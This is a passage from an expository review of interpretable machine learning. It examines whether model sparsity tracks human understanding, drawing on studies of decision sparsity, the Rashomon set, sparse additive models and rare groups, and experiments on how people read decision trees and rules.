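The value becomes less reassuring when some features cannot change. Sun and colleagues held age and sex fixed in a model of reoffending and found that, for 34% of the people rated high-risk, no change to the other features would reverse the rating. Retraining the model cut this to about 3%, while its accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

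The value also depends heavily on the reference. *Improving Decision Sparsity* shows that a distant reference tends to give a lower value, because replacing even one feature then makes a big difference. This is why the explanation for the 21-year-old applicant called for a 15-year credit history. The paper therefore adds two more measures. Closeness is the distance between the person and the reference. Credibility is how common the suggested profile is among people who got the other result, and it would be very low for a 21-year-old with a 15-year credit history. Neither measure counts parts, and both can get worse as an explanation gets shorter.

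A low value is also weak evidence that anyone understands the model. *Improving Decision Sparsity* proves that if every leaf with a favourable result can serve as a reference, a person's value is 1 whenever their leaf shares its last question with a leaf that gives the opposite result. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, this could be true of everyone who was refused, so each of them would get a one-feature explanation even though nobody could understand the model as a whole.

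### A formula learned from survey answers

The measures described so far come from researchers' ideas about what makes a model understandable. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to learn a measure from people's answers instead. They generated 1,000 random mathematical formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey, which drew 334 responses from universities and social media.

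Half the questions tested simulatability. One asked for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28, which is −41. The other half tested decomposability, for example by asking whether a formula stays within bounds as one variable changes. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer. For each group of similar formulas, Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, and then fitted a linear model to the results:

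score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the number of nodes in the formula. Non-arithmetic operations include sines and square roots, and a nesting is one of these operations applied directly to another.

Both x + y + z and sin(√(x × y)) have a size of five. Counting the sine of a square root as one nesting, their scores are:

- x + y + z: 79.1 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 77.1
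- sin(√(x × y)): 79.1 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 − 3.4 × 2 − 4.5 × 1 = 65.3

A plain sum would need 17 variables, and so a size of 33, to score as low as the second formula. If the learned weights are about right, methods that rank equations by number of nodes are mostly measuring the wrong property.

The weights are rough, because the model accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores and is based on 73 data points from respondents whose expertise was unevenly spread. Virgolin and colleagues then used the model in place of size to guide a search for formulas on 13 datasets. At the same level of trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the resulting formulas were at least as accurate as those from a search that minimised size. In the researchers' own judgement, they were also "arguably more interpretable".

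All four quantities in the learned formula are counts of parts, so it is more a refinement of sparsity than an alternative to it. The survey could hardly have produced a different kind of measure, because its formulas were random combinations of symbols such as x₁ and x₂. The answers therefore cannot show how much it helps to know what the variables mean.

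## Whether interpretability costs accuracy or only sparsity does

Whether interpretable models must be less accurate, as many people believe, depends on what "interpretable" means. Rudin and colleagues write that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in extremely small models, but that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. These claims would contradict each other if interpretability simply meant sparsity, but Rudin and colleagues define it by constraints suited to the domain.

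### Why very small models lose accuracy

Restricting a decision tree to fewer leaves can never improve the best possible fit to the training data. Every tree with at most five leaves is also a tree with at most ten, so the best tree with up to ten leaves must fit at least as well as the best with up to five. A tree with only one leaf makes the same prediction for everyone. On new data, however, a larger tree can do worse because it may have fitted noise, so removing leaves can improve accuracy up to a point.

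Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees fitted to the Monk 2 dataset, one by CART and one by GOSDT, and the smaller tree is more accurate. CART, a standard greedy method, chooses the split that looks best at each step and never revises it. GOSDT, a newer method, searches for the tree with the lowest sum of error and a penalty on the number of leaves.

| Method | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
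|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.74% | 69.44% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.07% | 73.15% |

The nine-leaf tree is more accurate than CART's 16-leaf tree even on the training data, which is possible only because CART didn't find the best 16-leaf tree. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of better optimisation, but it doesn't show that trees can be made sparser without losing accuracy.

*The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes the data. Each case is an invented robot with six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour, and there are 432 possible robots. A robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its attributes have their first listed value. For example, it might have a round head and a round body, but no smile, sword, red jacket or tie. The training set has 169 robots and no errors, and the test set contains all 432, including those 169.

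Of the 432 robots, 290 are outside the class, so always answering "no" is right 67% of the time. The accuracies that Rudin and colleagues report match the original training and test split. If they used it, the 16-leaf tree correctly classified 172 of the 263 robots it had not seen, and the nine-leaf tree 179. Always answering "no" would have correctly classified 185, more than either tree, so neither had learned the rule.

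A tree that tests in turn whether each attribute has its first value needs 41 leaves to represent the rule exactly, although the rule can be stated in one sentence. One program in the 1991 comparison constructed a new feature, the number of attributes with their first value, and classified every robot correctly by checking whether that number was 2. Neural networks also scored 100%, while two versions of ID3, an early tree method, scored 68% and 69%. So on this problem an interpretable model can be fully accurate, even though small trees are much less accurate. Real data seldom follow such a simple rule, and a program won't always be able to construct the right kind of feature.

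### The argument from many good models

Rudin and colleagues first argue that, in practice, people who understand a model can find and fix mistakes in the data or the goal, so the next version is more accurate. They also report that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, seems to be no more accurate than a very sparse tree that uses only a couple of variables.

They then argue that interpretable models do well even on fixed datasets, where nobody can make corrections. On tabular data, most algorithms predict about equally well, and logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is often difficult to beat. Neural networks have an advantage on images, but Rudin and colleagues cite many that are designed to be interpretable and match the accuracy of black boxes. Few of these networks would count as interpretable if interpretability meant having few parts.

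To explain the results on tables, they appeal to the Rashomon set, the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

Rashomon set = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

Here F is the family of models being considered, L is the average loss on the training data, and θ is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. If the best tree has an error rate of 20% and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree with an error rate of up to 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole family.

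A simplified calculation shows why a large Rashomon set might contain a simple model. Suppose a family includes 200 simple models, scattered through it at random. If the Rashomon ratio is 1%, the chance that at least one simple model is in the set is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the ratio is 0.01%, the chance is only 2%. But simple models are not scattered at random, and they might all be inaccurate. Semenova and colleagues instead assume that the simpler family can closely approximate the larger one, and prove from this that a simple and accurate model exists. Their proof applies to a given dataset only if the assumption holds for it.

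The Rashomon ratio is hard to compute, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check. If many different methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. They also fitted families of increasingly complex models, such as deeper trees, to 52 datasets. In every case, as complexity increased, the training error fell and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio at first stayed roughly steady or grew, then shrank. Models could therefore be simplified to the point where the error levelled off with almost no increase in training error, but simplifying them further raised it substantially.

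The Rashomon set also helps explain why people expect a trade-off. When people explain a black box with a simpler model, that model has to approximate one particular function, and the approximation will be imperfect. If they fit an interpretable model from scratch instead, they can choose any of the functions that predict well.

### Whether any result could refute the claim

A trade-off is unavoidable on the training data, because any constraint, such as a limit on a tree's leaves, can worsen the best possible fit but never improve it. So the claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy has to mean that the loss of accuracy on new data is usually negligible, or that the benefits of troubleshooting make up for it.

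A broad definition of interpretability makes it hard to test the claim that interpretability itself doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose a hospital's black box predicts correctly for 90% of patients and its best ten-leaf tree for 85%. A defender of the claim could say that the hospital should have chosen different constraints, that a better algorithm would have found a better tree, or that doctors who understood the tree would have spotted errors in the records. Each reply is sometimes correct, but if a defender can always use one of them, no result can count against the claim.

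Rudin and colleagues come close to this in discussing a hypothetical choice between an accurate robotic surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. They write that the choice is moot "once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon", and infer from image benchmarks that such a robot would be just as good. Nobody can check that prediction until someone builds the robot. Their main claim, that there is "no evidence of a general tradeoff", is more modest and easier to defend, because it can be true even if interpretability greatly reduces accuracy on particular datasets.

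A fair test would have experts choose the constraints before anyone fits a model, check that people understand the models that satisfy them, and then compare those models with the best black box on new data. Schneider and colleagues provide a method for part of this test. It searches for models that do well on both accuracy and their three interpretability measures. It returns a range of models, so an analyst can see how much accuracy is lost as those measures improve, but it does not check whether people understand the models.

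### What the benchmarks compared

One benchmark study compared black boxes with small models on 90 tabular datasets, each with two possible outcomes. The study counted a decision tree, rule set or logistic regression as comprehensible if it had at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients, a limit taken from the memory research discussed earlier. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests (which average many trees), support vector machines, and any tree, rule set or regression with more than 50 parts.

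The best black box beat the best small model on 62 of the 90 datasets. The gap was small on most datasets, but black boxes did much better on a few and small models did much better on a few others. Black boxes tended to have a larger advantage when a linear boundary could not separate the two outcomes. The researchers picked the best model on each side by its score on the test data, which favoured black boxes because there were more types of them. Since a small tree counts as a small model and a large one as a black box, the study mostly measures how much accuracy is lost by keeping models small.

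Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested a different kind of interpretable model, the generalized additive model. They compared seven types of it with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off. They assessed interpretability by inspecting the models' plots themselves, and did not limit the term to models with seven parts. The first study's definition of interpretability made a trade-off much more likely, but it may not explain the whole difference in results, because the two studies also used different datasets and methods.

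*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends on several others. Monk 2 is an extreme case. The task is to pick out robots with exactly two matching attributes, and no additive score with a single cut-off can accept those robots while rejecting the ones with one or three. Adding terms for combinations of inputs makes an additive model more accurate but harder to read.

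The benchmark of 216 datasets by Billa and colleagues, from January 2026, is often relevant to sparsity but cannot settle whether interpretability costs accuracy, because it includes no black boxes. They selected methods by model class and restricted their size, for example by limiting standard trees to six levels of questions. They then compared sparsity only between models of the same kind:

- On the 79 classification datasets, GOSDT's trees were much smaller than greedy trees and predicted about as well, with a slight advantage for the greedy trees. GOSDT took roughly 100 times as long to train.
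- On the 137 regression datasets, the lasso used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy.
- Adding powers and products of the inputs to the lasso made it more accurate but gave it many more terms.
- Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but lost ground on large ones. Its formulas stayed short however much data it had, and Billa and colleagues think that its strict preference for short formulas probably kept it from capturing finer patterns.

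Removing parts of a model therefore lowered accuracy only slightly when they contributed little, but lowered it more when the data could support a more detailed model. The GOSDT results also suggest that Monk 2 was an exception, since optimised trees were usually smaller than greedy ones but not usually more accurate.

### Asking users which models explain well

Textbook diagrams often place types of model along a curve, from linear regression, the easiest to explain and least accurate, to deep neural networks, the hardest to explain and most accurate. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) tested this ordering with medical students. One group of 100 saw predictions of heart disease from a table of 13 features, and another of 101 saw predictions of brain tumours from scans. The students rated how well each model's own output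 explained its prediction, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high).

| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The ratings fell into three groups rather than along a curve. Trees and forests were rated highest, the two models based on coefficients came next, and neural networks came last. On the heart data, a decision tree was both more accurate than linear regression and easier to explain, so choosing the tree involved no trade-off. On the brain scans, the neural network was far more accurate than the other models but had the worst rating.

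Model size had little to do with the ratings. A random forest of 100 trees scored about as well as a single tree, probably because Herm and colleagues did not show the students all 100. The students rated a picture of an explanation, and nobody tested whether they understood the model. The linear regression was also less accurate than always answering "no tumour", which would have been right for about 55% of the scans. A better linear model might have narrowed the accuracy gap.

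### What sparse additive models can hide

A sparse model can match a denser one in overall accuracy and still be worse in ways the average does not show. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared additive models on ten datasets, treating the whole class as interpretable. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The best additive models averaged 86.6%, the same as boosted trees that can combine features. But on one dataset of intensive-care patients, a random forest reached 86.0% and the best additive model only 83.5%.

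They mainly compared two versions of the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from many small trees. The dense version adds trees for each feature in turn, so every feature can contribute to the prediction. The sparse version always adds a tree for the feature that reduces the error most, so it may give little or no weight to a feature that overlaps with a stronger one.

To measure the difference, Chang and colleagues removed all the curves from a finished model and put them back one at a time, most useful first. A model scores near 0 if the first few curves provide nearly all of its predictive power, and near 50 if all the curves contribute equally. The dense version averaged 20.4 and the sparse version 16.2, a moderate difference.

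In data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, the dense version showed clear effects of race and sex on predicted reoffending, while the sparse version showed almost none. A model can ignore race and still pick up the same pattern through a correlated feature, such as a postcode. The sparse version accurately shows which inputs the model uses, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the data contain no racial bias.

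Chang and colleagues also compared the two versions' losses for different groups of people, in the Broward data and in US census data used to predict income. This loss measures error and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

| Group | People | Dense | Sparse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward: everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| Broward: White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| Broward: Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
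| Broward: Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Census: everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Census: White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
| Census: American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% |
| Census: other races | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |
| Census: women | 10,771 | 0.152 | 0.163 | +7.4% |
| Census: men | 21,790 | 0.321 | 0.336 | +4.8% |

They conclude that sparse additive models can be unfair to rare groups. This is plausible because a feature that matters only for a few people barely affects the average error, so a method that selects features by overall improvement will tend to leave it out. Deleting race from the dense model had a similar effect, raising the loss by 6.1% for Asian defendants but only 0.1% overall.

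The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Chang and colleagues tested on 15% of the data at a time, which included only about five Asian defendants, and the even smaller Native American group did better under the sparse model. Some of the larger percentages also come from dividing by a small starting loss. In absolute terms, the sparse model raised the loss in the census data more for men than for women (0.015 against 0.011), and about as much for American Indians as for White people. The clearest difference is in the "other races" group, whose loss rose by 0.027, about twice as much as for White people.

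Sparsity did not always make the curves less faithful to the data. In another test, Chang and colleagues kept the real features but generated new outcomes from models whose curves they knew, then checked how well each method recovered those curves. The sparse boosting machine did worse than the dense one. But FLAM, a method that penalises changes in each curve, had the best average score and nearly the lowest feature density. On real intensive-care data, however, FLAM missed sudden dips in the risk of death near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, all of which the dense boosting machine found. These dips probably occur because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

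On the Broward data, the sparse and dense versions had AUCs of 74.5% and 74.3%, so any reasonable Rashomon set of near-equally accurate models would include both, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer the dense one, which shows the effect of race. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) asks how to decide which of several equally accurate additive models best serves a particular user. An analyst who automatically picks the sparsest skips that decision and may choose the wrong model for someone checking for racial bias.

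## Experiments with people

Experiments that give people models of different sizes reach different conclusions about whether smaller models are easier to understand, depending on what the researchers measure. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. One model can be more comprehensible than another without being more plausible, and vice versa. People have usually performed tasks better with smaller models. But when asked which model or rule is more convincing, they have often shown no preference for smaller ones, and have sometimes preferred larger ones.

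### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues reported one of the first such experiments in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Their 51 participants were business students who had never used decision tables, decision trees or sets of rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the resulting decision beside each one. Given models for scoring credit applications, the students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

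The students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. All three formats can express the same decisions, so a model's format matters as well as its content. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students' answers were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that this relationship was weaker in parts of the study, and that nobody reported whether the students knew anything about lending. If they didn't, that may have made the larger models harder for them to use than for a loan officer.

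### Trees with up to 11 leaves

Five years after the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied the size of decision trees much more systematically. They recruited 69 people, 52 of whom finished all 98 questions: 26 students, 19 experts in data mining and 7 other computing specialists. Every tree sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and insects, using traits such as whether they have a backbone or lay eggs. The researchers chose animals because everyone would know enough about them. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

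| Task | What people had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Say which traits would have to change for the tree to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | Find an unusual trait within a class, such as a bird that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

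The number of leaves was not the best predictor of how people did. Piltaver and colleagues also recorded what they call question depth, how far down the tree a person must go to answer a particular question. Suppose the first question in a tree with ten leaves is whether an animal gives milk, and a yes leads straight to the label "mammal". A person can then classify an antelope in one step, however many leaves the tree has for other animals, but might need six steps to classify a frog.

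In the classification task, the researchers made 18 comparisons between questions that differed only in depth. People took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 of them and rated it significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but the effect was generally weaker and disappeared when the question was trivial. The gap between the effects of depth and leaves was smaller in the validation and discovery tasks, which require people to look at more of the tree. Neither depth nor the number of leaves had a clear effect on whether people got the answer right.

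Counting leaves worked much better when the researchers asked about the tree as a whole. The 52 respondents rated 11 trees from very easy to very difficult to comprehend, and Piltaver and colleagues compared the average ratings with several measures of size:

| Measure | Correlation with average rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
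| Number of branches at each split | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.97 is very strong, and it is the best evidence in this literature that sparsity can serve as a proxy for interpretability. However, the conditions were very favourable, because all 11 trees concerned the same animals, used the same meaningful labels and had the same visual style, and none had more than about ten leaves. An analyst choosing between two versions of one small tree can therefore rely on the number of leaves with some confidence. The study gives much less reason to use that number to compare a tree about animals with a tree about loans.

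Lipton's distinction between the total size of a model and the work needed for a single prediction helps explain how the two results fit together. People judging the whole tree care about how many leaves it has, while people classifying one animal care about how far away its leaf is. Piltaver and colleagues suggest that learning methods should put the most common or important cases near the top. They also propose a measure that adds up the number of branches a person meets on the way to each leaf and gives more weight to leaves that contain more cases. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.94, slightly below that of counting leaves. But the raters had no reason to care about some animals more than others, so their ratings were not a good test of a measure designed for users who do.

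Presentation mattered about as much as size. When respondents compared trees side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They preferred a coloured diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful labels to meaningless ones by 1.54. Freitas's point about relabelling a tree's variables therefore has experimental support, although these ratings are opinions, not test scores. Checking a statement with a "not" in it also slowed people down more than any change to the tree did.

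Experience also made a large difference in the harder tasks. Experts found the unusual trait 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students. Piltaver and colleagues warn that surveys of students alone, like the one by Huysmans and colleagues, could give biased results.

### Which parts slow people down

A tree's leaves are all one kind of part, but most models have several kinds, and a designer who can remove only some of them needs to know which give people the most trouble. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured this with sets of rules that recommended meals to aliens in one version and medicines in the other. The aliens were fictional, so participants could not answer from prior knowledge.

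Participants saw a set of rules and three observations about an alien. They worked out the recommendation, checked one they were given, or said whether changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation was right. Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's output, how often the input conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts. For example, a designer could define "condition A" as "fever and cough" and use that name in later lines, or write out the full phrase every time. The researchers count this as one concept either way, and they tested both versions.

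The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | +13.0 seconds | +7.9 seconds |
| One more appearance of each input condition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

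Going from two lines to ten would therefore add 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five would add about 24. The effects of repeating conditions were too small to distinguish from zero. A measure of size that gave equal weight to a line, a concept and a repeated condition would be a poor predictor of how long people need. Virgolin and colleagues' formula, learned from survey answers, likewise gave very different weights to different parts of an equation.

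Lage and colleagues expected names to help, because they make each line shorter, but people were slower with them. They suggest that definitions may make the rules harder to scan. Another possible reason is that a new name is not yet a chunk in Miller's sense, so someone who has just seen "condition A" for the first time has to look it up. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts did sometimes make people faster, but people could recognise those concepts.

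This complicates the idea that a lender can make a model easier to understand by grouping 20 inputs into five scores. A loan officer who uses the scores every day will learn what they mean and may come to think in terms of them, but an applicant who sees them once has five new concepts to understand. Participants in the alien experiments were in the applicant's position, since every question was about a different alien and the definitions had no use outside the experiment.

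None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, possibly because Lage and colleagues asked people to put accuracy first and speed second, so anyone who found a question hard took longer over it. They also excluded people who couldn't answer the practice questions, and kept only 367 of the 900 they recruited. The results therefore describe people who could already use the rules reasonably well, and might be different for those who gave up or guessed.

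A larger experiment did find an effect on accuracy. Slack and colleagues tested 1,000 people on decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks, and counted the operations a person needs to run each model by hand. Answering three questions in a tree takes three comparisons. A linear model with three inputs takes seven operations: three multiplications, three additions (including the constant) and a comparison with the cut-off. As the number of operations rose, people became less accurate, both at working out a prediction and at working out what would happen if an input changed. Counting operations also makes it possible to compare trees with linear models without knowing how many coefficients are equivalent to one leaf. But it treats a comparison and a multiplication as equally hard, and most people would probably find multiplication harder to do in their heads.

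### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Many people want interpretable models so that they can tell when a prediction is wrong, not just work out what the model will predict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants saw a model that predicted apartment prices from either two features or eight. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw it as a black box. The models were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the number of features or from whether they could see the calculation.

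People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than others did. People who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who could not, apparently because the extra detail gave them too much to attend to.

Later papers disagree about the first of these findings. Lage and colleagues correctly report that longer explanations and black boxes were harder to simulate, while a review of cognitive biases reports the opposite. But citing the experiment only as support for small, transparent models leaves out the finding about mistakes. A hospital can't assume that doctors will overrule a model when it goes wrong just because they can follow its arithmetic.

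Trust is not a reliable sign of understanding. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust. Whether the detailed explanations looked better or worse would therefore have depended on whether a designer measured trust or over-reliance.

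### Which of two rules sounds right

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility by showing people pairs of rules and asking which was more plausible. One pair was about mushrooms:

- If the gills are broad, the stalk is smooth above the ring, there is one ring and the spore print is brown, then the mushroom is edible.
- If the mushroom smells of anise, then it is edible.

The rules came from learning programs, and the researchers mostly paired a long rule with a short one that covered a similar number of cases. They chose topics that participants could understand but probably didn't know well enough to tell which rule was true. They recruited participants in the United States, Britain and Canada through a crowdsourcing site. Participants answered on a scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other.

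| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in countries | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People preferred the longer rules for two of the four subjects, cities and mushrooms, and had no clear preference by length for the other two. This is evidence against the assumption that short rules are more convincing, but weaker evidence that long rules are. The correlation was highest for mushrooms, although that result comes from only ten pairs of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues treated each of the 250 judgments as a separate data point, so their statistics show only that people reliably preferred the longer rules in those ten pairs. Another ten pairs might have given a different result.

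A rule's content can easily outweigh its length when people rate rules. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to a rule that based the same conclusion on having at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. The preferred rule was shorter, but people would probably have preferred it even if it had been longer.

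Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for an explanation in the psychology of probability. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and used to be concerned with social justice. 85% of them said that she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. People make this mistake because the extra detail makes the description sound more like Linda, and they judge probability by resemblance.

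The comparison with rules is inexact because adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make its conclusion more probable, whereas adding a detail to a claim about Linda can only make the claim less probable. For example, a fever and a rash together are stronger evidence of measles than a fever alone. So a person who prefers the longer of two rules isn't necessarily making a logical error, but would be if the data supported both equally well.

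A simpler possibility is that some people misread "and". A host who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting everyone in either group, not just people in both. A reader who understands a rule this way will think each extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it makes it cover fewer. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a second group the same pairs of rules, but first asked them questions they could answer only if they knew every condition had to hold.

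With a harder entry quiz, the proportion who failed rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for those about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities vanished (the correlation was −0.03), while the correlation for mushrooms fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference for longer rules about cities, but only part of the preference for longer rules about mushrooms. Since the harder quiz also screened out less careful people, it is unclear how much of the change came from understanding "and".

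In a third experiment, the researchers told people how well each rule fitted the data. Here is a pair about films:

- English-language films are bad: true of 518 out of 995 films, or 52%.
- English-language films released in 2010 are bad: true of 29 out of 55 films, or 53%.

The second rule is one percentage point more accurate, but its figure comes from so few films that its margin of error is about four times as large. People paid attention to the percentages and ignored the number of films. The correlation between a rule's percentage and its plausibility was 0.24 when people could see the percentage and zero when they couldn't, while the number of films made no significant difference. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them better, so an analyst who shows both figures may push people towards long rules for a bad reason.

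Kliegr (2017) concluded in *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-based Machine Learning Models* that more concise models would reduce many of the biases. This is compatible with recommending longer rules for a different purpose. If people like long rules partly because they misread them, then a designer should add conditions to gain acceptance but remove them to help people understand the model.

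### What doctors accept

The people in these experiments didn't know much about mushrooms or traffic accidents. For doctors, who know the subject of the medical rules they judge, a rule's content seems to matter more than its length. Pazzani and colleagues asked neurologists how willing they were to use rules for diagnosing dementia that a computer had learned from patients' records. Whether a rule conflicted with what the neurologists already knew predicted their answers better than its length did.

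Such conflicts are easy to produce by accident. Suppose a program learns that patients who don't know today's date, but have a few other characteristics, are usually healthy. The pattern might be real in the data, because the other characteristics indicate health, but a neurologist will object to a rule that treats confusion as a sign of health. Pazzani and colleagues changed their program so that it would not use a fact as evidence for one diagnosis if it generally pointed to another. Experts found the rules more acceptable under this constraint, a form of monotonicity, which concerns which diagnosis a fact can support and not the number of conditions in a rule.

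Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The experts preferred naive Bayes, a method that weighted every fact about the patient and sorted the facts into those for and against the diagnosis. Gamberger and Lavrač used a program that added "supporting factors" to its rules, which were facts that the rule did not need but that were much more common in patients with the disease. Medical experts found that these factors made the rules more plausible.

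This preference may arise because a rule can identify something without describing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant", which is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo but doesn't mention that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. A doctor may likewise find a rule based on a single test result incomplete, since it leaves out most of what the doctor knows about the disease. A longer rule that included this knowledge would be no better for sorting patients, but it would be easier to check against experience.

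All of this assumes that people know what the conditions mean. A rejected loan applicant can understand "insufficient income" but might not know what a lender means by "low character", so an explanation consisting only of "low character" is short but useless. Some researchers have recently begun asking people to score how well they understand each feature in a dataset, so that a learning method can favour features that are both predictive and easy to understand. Under such scores, a model that uses three features people understand counts as more interpretable than one that uses three features they don't.

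### Two studies that people cite for opposite conclusions

Researchers cite the same experiments on both sides of the argument about model size. Freitas cites Allahyari and Lavesson's 2011 survey and the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues as showing that people found larger models more understandable. Piltaver and colleagues cite both as showing the opposite.

Allahyari and Lavesson showed students pairs of models and asked which was more understandable. Piltaver and colleagues report that there were 50 students, while Fürnkranz and colleagues report 100. Several tree-learning and rule-learning programs produced the models from two datasets, one about labour and the other about contact lenses. Students found the larger models more understandable for the labour data and the smaller ones more understandable for the contact lens data. Freitas and Piltaver and colleagues therefore each describe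 the result correctly for only one of the datasets. Lage and colleagues are more accurate in writing that larger models can "sometimes" be more interpretable.

Allahyari and Lavesson's summary of their results probably added to the confusion. They wrote that a model's size and its understandability were sometimes "negatively correlated", meaning that people understood larger models less well. But Fürnkranz quotes this sentence in the slides for a talk, *On the Understandability of Rule Learning* (2017), as evidence against the assumption that smaller models are easier to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues' later paper correctly reports that the two datasets gave opposite results. Piltaver and colleagues had made a similar slip in 2014. They wrote that people dislike models that are too simple and that it is "therefore" no surprise that comprehensibility falls as size increases, but if people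 dislike simple models, one would expect comprehensibility to rise.

Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that the students preferred larger models of the labour data because they already knew something about the subject. The extra steps and attributes may have helped them follow the decision, whereas with contact lenses they had no knowledge to connect the steps to. This is plausible and fits what doctors say about short rules. But two datasets can differ in many ways, so a study with one familiar and one unfamiliar subject can't show that familiarity was the cause.

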